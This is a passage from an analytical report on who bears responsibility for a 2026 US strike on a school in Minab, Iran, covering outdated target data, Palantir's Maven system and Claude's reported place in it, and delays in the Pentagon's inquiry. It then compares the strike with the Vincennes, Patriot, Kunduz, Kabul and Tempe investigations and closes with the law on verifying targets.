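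The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the official database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. During the fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out longstanding deficiencies. The agency therefore had plenty of warning that such errors were likely, even if nobody there knew about this building.

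When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but said that its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. This doesn't explain why several reviews left the entry unchanged. The reviewers may have had a clear duty to correct it, or they may have looked at the site for some other purpose. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that specialists designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. The official added that the entry might not be reviewed again until the military considers a strike. If so, the last reliable chance to catch the mistake came in early 2026, when planners had the least time.

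### More than 1,000 targets in a day

In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* repeated, that hundreds of new locations had been added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the assault. Analysts therefore had more entries to check in less time.

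The target itself did not require this haste, since the school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as a rushed response to an attack. The missile launcher and the warehouse differ in the same way.

Checking the list seems to have been feasible, based on a rough calculation. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, as in the warehouse case, 1,000 targets need about 333 hours, or 17 hours each from twenty people. If it takes two hours, a hundred people would need 20 hours each. The DIA and Centcom might not have had that many trained people free, but they could have started with the oldest entries. The planners' images of the Minab site were about seven years old, so the site would have been near the top of a list sorted by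 age.

#### The checks that should have come before the strike

According to Albergotti's sources, people normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for closer analysis, in which software compares old and new satellite images. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that analysis for Minab. Another procedure, target vetting, is optional and checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

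The school appeared on lists of what Senator Kaine's office calls "verified" targets. If the planners saw that label too, they had a reason to believe that someone else had already checked the targets, much as the warehouse approver trusts an entry that the reviewer has passed.

Civilian-harm specialists map where civilians live and work, and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. Officials told Bloomberg that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff across the Pentagon by about 90%, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their review was not compulsory, so the officials describe a missed chance to catch the mistake, not a broken rule. One person could hardly have examined the 1,000 targets on the first day's list, so cutting the team to this size came close to deciding that it would not check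 them.

#### Warnings about old data

In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that senior military officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings appeared within the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. Two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, according to CNN's story on the website of KEYT, a local television station.

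It matters whether these warnings concerned Minab in particular. A warning beside a single entry that nobody had confirmed it since 2019 would have given the commander a specific reason to stop. If the same warning appeared beside most of the list, it revealed little about any one building, and commanders may have been used to dismissing it, but it would still have shown that the list as a whole was unsafe to use without more checking. CNN's sources say that the decision to proceed contributed directly to the strike on the school. The published accounts do not include the wording of the warnings or the number of entries that carried them.

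### Maven in the Iran campaign

Centcom used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The system combines data from more than 150 sources. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same program.

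The compound in Minab was already in the database, so the AI did not have to detect it. According to The Free Press Journal, its old entry went through Maven along with many others and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials have not said publicly whether an algorithm ranked it highly or a planner included every IRGC site in the region.

People familiar with the inquiry said that, in earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and judging whether each target fitted the aims of the operation. Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. This is the time taken to prepare lists, not to review the Minab entry, so unlike the figure of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna, it can't show how carefully the person who signed off on the target examined it. The inquiry has studied computer logs that might show this, but the Pentagon has not published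 them.

#### What the staff expected and what Palantir promised

Officials in the inquiry said some Centcom staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

Palantir made two claims in its statement. People familiar with its contracts supported the first, saying that the government is responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They also said that users can come to expect more of a system than its contract promises. The second claim concerns what Maven was supposed to do, which Palantir changed after the strike. The company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers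 may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies.

Adding the safeguard after the strike suggests that it was technically possible and that Palantir could supply it without waiting for the military to replace its old database, though it does not prove that leaving it out was negligent. Neither the company nor the Pentagon has explained who could have asked for it earlier. The new functions could strengthen the habit officials complained about, because staff now have more reason to assume that Maven will catch an old record.

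Bloomberg's account and CNN's are hard to reconcile. If the staff were waiting for Maven to flag old data, it presumably had not done so. But CNN's sources say that the platform for developing targets did contain warnings and that senior commanders bypassed them. The two accounts may describe different programs, or different people looking at different screens. Commanders may also have dismissed the warnings before their subordinates received a list without any, in which case the staff would have relied on a safeguard that their superiors had already overridden.

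#### Claude's role

Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven during the campaign, which led to early speculation that a chatbot had chosen the school. No public evidence shows that Claude selected this target. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but other accounts do not confirm this. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents within Maven, while Maven itself can suggest targets. The former defence official quoted by Reader Supported News said that planners can use AI tools such as Claude to generate target lists from the database, but this describes what the system can do, not what happened with Minab. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology site heise online, concludes that Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting targets.

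A summary by Claude could still have contributed by repeating its sources' description of the site as an IRGC facility, which would have made the outdated record look more convincing. There is no public evidence of this either, and the record would have misled a human reader in the same way.

Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the strike. Its dispute with the Pentagon in the same period concerned other uses of Claude. According to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Heeding that warning would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the targets.

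### What US leaders have said

President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then promised to accept the results of the Pentagon's investigation, according to KTNV, a local television station. In June he said "nobody" had targeted the school deliberately. On 14 July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever "be able to say what happened there."

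Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. His office referred questions about the strike and the role of AI to Centcom, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, also pointed to the unfinished investigation. These replies leave out who checked the target. The claim that nobody meant to hit a school is probably true, but it doesn't rebut an accusation of carelessness.

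#### An investigation without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Hindustan Times. The formal inquiry began in March under a general from outside Centcom. CNN reported, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and sent their findings to Centcom in April. An official told CNN that the inquiry then needed more time because the mistakes went back years.

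By early July, nobody had asked the DIA to review the Minab strike, although the agency almost always examines all the available intelligence after a notable strike to work out what happened. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director lost his job afterwards. Sources also said Centcom had restricted access to the interviews, so commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

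In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian casualties in Iran, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful" a week later. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of finishing it, but the Pentagon decides when it is finished.

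On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which cites the school and the changes to the Pentagon's system for protecting civilians. Two weeks later an Iranian vice-president said that Iran was pursuing legal action in the United States and four European countries over the strike. By late November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published its findings or announced that it had disciplined anyone.

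### Four explanations of the strike

#### Human error and a bad database

Albergotti's article appeared on the US news site Semafor in March, when many people were blaming AI for the strike. He argues that people chose the compound as a target long before the war, and that human analysts then missed the changes in the satellite images and the public information about a school. He thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare images and search far more material than people can.

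Later reporting has supported the first part of this argument. The second part is weaker, because Maven was available and the school was attacked anyway. Software could have compared the images or searched the internet, but only if someone had set it up to do so or asked it to. Albergotti also thought that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target, but if CNN's later report is right, senior commanders had been told of a reason to doubt it.

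#### A flawed process, with or without AI

Crootof, a law professor, thinks the main problem is how the Pentagon selects targets, and that asking whether AI was involved misses this. She points out that experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. The Pentagon responded in 2022 with a plan to reduce such mistakes and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but eliminated their positions under Hegseth.

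The outdated records from Syria support Crootof's view that the problem is older than the current technology. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on old images was common. He said such images are only the start of a targeteer's work, and called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards." But Crootof also argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and adds overconfidence, and that companies whose contracts protect them from liability have little reason to play down what their products can do.

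#### Too much reliance on AI

The officials in the inquiry list overreliance on AI as one of several preventable failures, along with outdated intelligence, haste and staff cuts. To show that this overreliance made a difference, they would need evidence that the same staff would have checked the site if they had not had Maven. Nobody has published such evidence. Without Maven, the planners might have relied on the outdated record just as uncritically.

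AI could also have had a less direct effect. A staff that needs hours to prepare a list may be unable to propose 1,000 targets at short notice, so its commanders have to choose fewer or start later. Maven removed that limit, but checking whether a building was still a military site took as long as before. The officials' account fits this explanation, although they emphasise the staff's trust in the software.

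#### Recklessness

The UN fact-finding mission went further than the others. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, as Hindustan Times reports. The mission said that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It concluded that they had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. (The legal meaning of recklessness is a separate matter.)

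The finding depends on what US forces knew. An old record alone shows carelessness at most, but warnings that commanders received and ignored would be strong evidence of awareness. US forces may also have had a chance to notice the mistake after the first missile. The research group Forensic Architecture argued in July that they could have reassessed the target before later strikes, because Iranian news outlets had been reporting since 1:47 p.m. that the building was a school.

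The mission's 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. The White House did not answer the finding in detail. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### Diffusion of responsibility or neglected duties?

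Diffusion of responsibility caused the strike only if people took less care because they expected someone or something else to do the checking. Many people contributed to the strike, but that doesn't establish that they took less care for this reason. A simpler explanation is that particular people had clear duties and neglected them.

| Participant | Reported act or omission | How well attested | Possible excuse |
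|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Recorded changes in a system without a link to the target database | Anonymous officials, in several news reports | Reported the changes and may have thought that was enough |
| DIA | Left the record unchanged through several reviews | Anonymous officials; the agency has not answered the point | Old software and too few staff |
| Centcom staff | Trusted Maven to find old data | Officials in the inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg | Little time, and a list that others had verified |
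| Palantir | Added further checks only after the strike | An anonymous source; its denial of responsibility is on record | The government was responsible for the data |
| Anthropic | Supplied a model used within Maven | Widely reported, but nothing links the model to this target | No known part in the choice |
| Senior commanders | Bypassed warnings about old data | Anonymous sources, speaking to CNN | The warnings may have covered much of the list |
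| Hegseth and Trump | Cut civilian-harm staff; ordered a large attack at short notice | Anonymous officials; Crootof also describes the cuts | Probably knew nothing about this building |

The best evidence for diffusion is that Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated records, while Palantir considered this the government's job. Each side could believe that the other was responsible for the check. This resembles the volunteer's dilemma, except that the staff were relying on software that nobody had assigned to the task. The label "verified" may have had a similar effect. But we don't know how many people held this expectation, or whether they would have looked at newer images without it.

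Diffusion explains the commanders' reported behaviour less well. Someone who assumes that a colleague has checked the data has no reason to keep assuming it after being told that the data need checking. CNN's sources say that commanders went ahead because they were in a hurry, and do not mention any belief that the data had been checked. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career for which he could barely find people in 2017. That shortage may excuse an overworked targeteer, but it does not excuse a commander who knew about it and still approved the full list.

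If CNN's account is correct, the strike did not leave a responsibility gap. Senior commanders knew that the data were old, had the authority to order more checks or attack fewer targets, and were not responding to an emergency. Even without knowing about the school, they could have known that a long list of unchecked buildings would probably contain mistakes. Thompson's argument that executives must answer for the kinds of mistakes they should have expected therefore applies to the commanders. It also applies to Hegseth if he cut the civilian-harm teams without arranging for anyone else to do their work.

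If CNN's sources are wrong, or if the warnings never reached the people who approved the list, the case looks more like the warehouse. The analyst knew about the changes but could not remove the target, and the people who could remove it did not know about the changes. Even then, whoever decided whether to use the optional vetting procedure and how many targets to attack on the first day would be accountable for those decisions.

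Neglect and diffusion could also have worked together. Staff who feel responsible for the targets will probably object when a commander skips a check, but if they trust the software and the earlier reviews, nobody objects. Investigators should be able to test this by using the inquiry's logs and interviews to find out which warnings appeared beside the Minab entry, who dismissed them, and whether anyone further down the chain saw them.

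## Earlier accident investigations and who was punished

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Minab strike, but official findings exist for several older disasters. Crews relied on computerised air defences when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. US strikes on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021 involved no AI recommendation, so they show how far responsibility can spread without one. A self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its human supervisor was not asked to approve its actions, because the car kept driving unless she intervened.

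### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers had less than one minute to decide. Both figures come from the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and his superiors' comments.

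People often cite this case as an example of automation bias, which Crootof calls a primary cause. She writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and that the crew then fired despite contradictory data, such as a fighter being half the size of an airliner.

Fogarty's findings contradict most of this. The Aegis tapes show that the plane climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian code, and the crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, saw the same. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and the radar operators could not judge a contact's size. A crew member labeled the track on the ship's large screen "F-14", an American-made fighter that Iran flew.

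The label probably came from misuse of a device that reads transponder codes. The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft had aimed the device at the airliner during takeoff, but it did not follow the plane automatically. For almost 90 seconds it stayed aimed at the airport, where it may have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

Shortly before Rogers fired, a petty officer began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was unconsciously making the evidence fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Three other sailors supported his reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently, so their agreement may have added little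 evidence.

The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. The crew therefore relied too little on the computers when judging altitude.

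Automation bias may still have played a smaller part. The sailor with the transponder device trusted a single reading that never recurred. Once a colleague's guess became the label on the large screen, it also looked like output from the system, much as an old database entry looks like a current fact to the warehouse approver. The screen could not show altitude in real time, which made the mistake harder to catch. Crowe thought Aegis had worked as designed but recommended redesigning its displays.

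#### People who could have stopped it

Several people had doubts or better information. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two crew members thought the plane was carrying pilgrims and remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged that the plane was no threat and turned to another aircraft. The regional commander agreed to the attack on condition that the Vincennes warned the plane first, but he had no live data to check what it was.

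This looks like diffusion of responsibility, though the evidence fits other explanations too. The captain of the Sides may have assumed that the crew of the Vincennes, a cruiser with better equipment, knew more than he did. He may also have been too busy to wonder what they would do.

#### How the blame disappeared

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. Crowe defended Rogers for relying on his team, because nobody can double-check every report in battle. The air-defence adviser had in turn relied on the petty officers, and combat stress partly explained their mistakes. Each excuse is plausible, but together they leave nobody on the ship to blame. Fogarty wrote that Iran must share the responsibility for letting an airliner fly towards a battle, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

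Crist was harder on the adviser than Crowe was. He thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. In a cover memo to Crist, the Department of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported. Weeks earlier, according to Time magazine, leaks had suggested that the blame would fall on the men who operated Aegis and not on the machine, but in the end it fell on neither. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million.

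### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile system offers a clearer example of automation bias. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so the operators in the two shootdowns saw a wrong classification made by software, unlike the crew of the Vincennes.

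The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found three main shortcomings:

- The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Data links between air-defence units were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot worked largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but not the war they were in.

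In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew only that the software was 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft would not have known this.

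Training had also left operators less able to notice such mistakes. Patriot officers had spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. The Register (2004) reported that the British defence ministry also cited the failure to identify the aircraft, but added that the US troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them.

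The Defense Science Board named no individuals. If the crews followed their procedures and training, punishing them would have been unfair. But whoever left the identification system unrepaired after it failed in exercises could have foreseen such mistakes and, by Thompson's standard, had no good excuse. The board proposed changes to software, displays and training, and wanted operators to have more control. In the Vincennes case, by contrast, the captain might have saved the airliner by paying more attention to his computers. The value of more human control therefore depends on whether the person or the machine has the better information.

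### Kunduz and Kabul: long chains without an AI recommendation

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed at least 42 people. The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, described the mistakes the following month. The crew had taken off early without the usual briefing, and the target's coordinates at first directed their sensors to an empty field. They then searched for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft's instruments later pointed to the correct building, the crew still relied on the description.

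The special forces commander who authorised the attack could not see either building. Shortly before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters. The hospital was on headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. The charity telephoned US officers 12 minutes into the attack. Headquarters took another 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and the gunship had stopped firing by then.

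The Kunduz case has the same structure as the warehouse case, although nobody in Kunduz had a ranked list or a score from a model. Headquarters had the record that could have saved the hospital, the crew could see the target, and the commander had authority over the strike. In April 2016 the US military announced administrative penalties for 16 people, including a general. It acknowledged that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but prosecuted no one because the attack on a hospital was unintentional.

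On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport. Three days later, a US drone crew followed a white car in the city for about eight hours, mistakenly believing that its driver was preparing another attack. He worked for an American aid organisation. The military killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children, in a drone strike.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. The drone's video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He recommended giving someone on the strike team the job of questioning its conclusions. This would address diffusion of responsibility directly, because no one on the team had a specific duty to raise doubts, though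 anyone could have. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one.

Crootof attributes both strikes to confirmation bias, which led the operators to read ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. The Kabul team had eight hours, so extra time does not always prevent this error. A team that spends longer looking for confirmation can become more certain without becoming more accurate. But the Kabul team also faced time pressure, because the threat of another bombing meant it could not wait indefinitely.

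### Tempe: one person supervising a car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

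- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. During this delay the operator received no alert.
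- 0.2 seconds before impact, an alert finally sounded.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator began to steer.

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had glanced down 23 times in the previous three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its force.

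An earlier alert might also have helped. At 45 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second, and Tempe police calculated that it could stop in roughly 22 metres under hard braking. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would therefore have needed about 52 metres to stop, or 2.6 seconds' warning. The car's sensors had detected an object three seconds earlier than that. Uber could not have sounded an alarm for every object near the road, but its design relied on the operator to notice, without help, something the car had already partly detected.

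Uber had removed other protections. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off during automated driving because the two could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). A second operator might also have relaxed, as the two-person crews in the automation experiments apparently did, but would have found it hard not to notice a colleague watching television.

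The NTSB treated the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had cameras that could have revealed her behaviour, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. It had rewarded her for good performance the previous autumn. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did among the contributing factors.

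Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

Her case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a real chance to prevent the crash. But she had no control over the missing alert, the disabled brakes or the empty second seat, and nobody faced charges for those.

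### Why only one person went to court

| Case | Time available | What the system showed | Who approved or supervised | Main causes found | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes, with under 1 for the decision | Correctly, a climbing plane with a civilian code | The captain, with the regional commander's agreement | Crew errors under stress; Iran's decision to let the airliner fly | Captain and regional commander: none. Crew: one censure, later withdrawn. United States: payment to families |
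| Patriot, 2003 | Not given in the Defense Science Board's summary | Wrongly, missiles instead of allied aircraft | Battery crews using largely automatic software | Poor identification and data links; trust in the software | Tornado case: Central Command cleared the crew. The board named nobody and proposed technical and training changes |
| Kunduz, 2015 (no AI recommendation) | About half an hour of firing, over half of it after the hospital's call | No recommendation; instruments pointed first to a field, later to the right building | A special forces commander, relying on the gunship's crew | Haste, faulty equipment, fixation on a description, broken rules | 16 people, including a general: administrative penalties. No prosecutions |
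| Kabul, 2021 (no AI recommendation) | About eight hours of surveillance | No recommendation; video with a child visible two minutes before launch | A strike team and its commander | Confirmation bias and poor communication | Nobody punished |
| Tempe, 2018 (supervision, not sign-off) | 5.6 seconds from detection, 0.2 from the alert | A vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, never a pedestrian | One operator | Her distraction; failures by Uber and Arizona; the pedestrian's crossing | Operator: criminal conviction and probation. Uber: no charges, a settlement. Arizona: safety recommendations |

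In the Vincennes, Patriot and Kabul cases, blame was spread so widely that no individual was held responsible. In Tempe, the criminal blame fell on the last person who could have acted. Kunduz falls between these outcomes, since many people received penalties but nobody went to court.

Civilian courts may explain part of the difference. After the Vincennes and Kabul attacks, the department that had carried out the attack also decided whether to punish anyone, whereas the prosecutors in Arizona did not work for Uber. But they did not charge the company. A negligence charge is easier to bring against a person who looked away from the road than against an organisation in which different people removed the second operator, designed the delay and neglected the recordings.

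The Tempe operator was also alone and on camera. A prosecutor could count her glances, whereas Fogarty's team could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had done at their consoles. Good records of one person's conduct can therefore concentrate blame on that person if nobody records the decisions above them as well. Yet the military had hours of video from Kabul and still punished no one, so evidence alone does not explain who was punished.

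A finding that someone broke a rule better explains who was punished in these cases. The operator in Tempe ignored her duty to monitor the road, and some of those involved in Kunduz violated the rules of engagement. Investigators cleared the captain of the Vincennes and the crew that shot down the Tornado because they had acted within their rules, and Said found no violation in Kabul. The nationality of the victims explains less, since the Patriot crews killed British and American airmen.

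If this pattern is general, the warehouse approver is fairly safe from formal punishment as long as ninety seconds per entry is the official procedure. An approver who broke that procedure to check one entry for twenty minutes would be more exposed, even if the check saved lives. The commander who wrote the procedure would be the safest. However, an institution that does not want to punish its members can decide that they followed the rules, so that finding may sometimes be a result of leniency and not its cause. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations reliably, particularly because Tempe combined a civilian court, a lone operator and a clear breach.

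### What the investigators could not show

These investigations all began because people had died, so they can show how a safeguard failed but not how often it works. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, and Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Nobody investigated the times a Patriot operator noticed a wrong classification and held fire, or an Uber operator looked up from a phone in time. We therefore cannot calculate from these disasters how much a short deadline or a second person changes the risk.

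Witnesses' memories were poor even a few days later. One sailor on the Vincennes recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet. Investigators concluded that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. Without the ship's tapes, Fogarty might well have accepted that the plane was descending, because several witnesses said so.

Most of the investigators worked for the institution they were examining. Fogarty was a senior officer at Central Command, which oversaw operations in the Gulf, and reported to its commander. He had no access to the airliner's flight recorder, and his formal hearings lasted a week. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and several members of its task force worked for defence contractors. The investigators had more reason to blame equipment, stress or a foreign government than to blame the superiors who would read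 their findings. None of this proves that they were wrong, and Fogarty published evidence that embarrassed the crew.

The NTSB, which is independent of both Uber and Arizona, traced the crash to higher levels of authority than the military investigators did in their cases, reaching Uber's management and Arizona's regulators. But it does not assign blame or liability, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

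## Laws, directives and contracts: who has to answer

In Kunduz and Tempe, punishment followed a finding that someone had broken a rule. Different parties are subject to different rules. The approver and the commander answer under the law of war and their own army's regulations, the vendor and the model provider answer mainly under their contracts, and European hospitals will answer under the EU's AI Act.

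### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that customary international law contains similar duties.

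The approver and the commander both decide on the attack, and the reviewer arguably helps to plan it. The data maintainer does neither, so they probably have no personal duty under Article 57 to check the warehouse entry, even though they are the one who knows how old it is.

How much the approver has to do depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it said this means what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. If a missile launcher is about to drive off, a three-minute check may be all that is feasible. The warehouse approver could also argue that ninety seconds allowed only a glance. The commander can't use this excuse as easily, because he set the pace when he planned the attack. If an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by leaving less time for it, the duty would mean very little. The commander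 may still have a good military reason to hurry, but he would have to state it.

Courts judge such decisions by the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating the Norwegian province of Finnmark, because he had honestly but wrongly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him. Gary Corn, a former lawyer for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, applies a similar test to AI. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Corn said the Minab inquiry would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. By this test, a system's good average record would not excuse an approver who knew that most of its mistakes came from old entries but didn't check the date.

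### Why many omissions may add up to no crime

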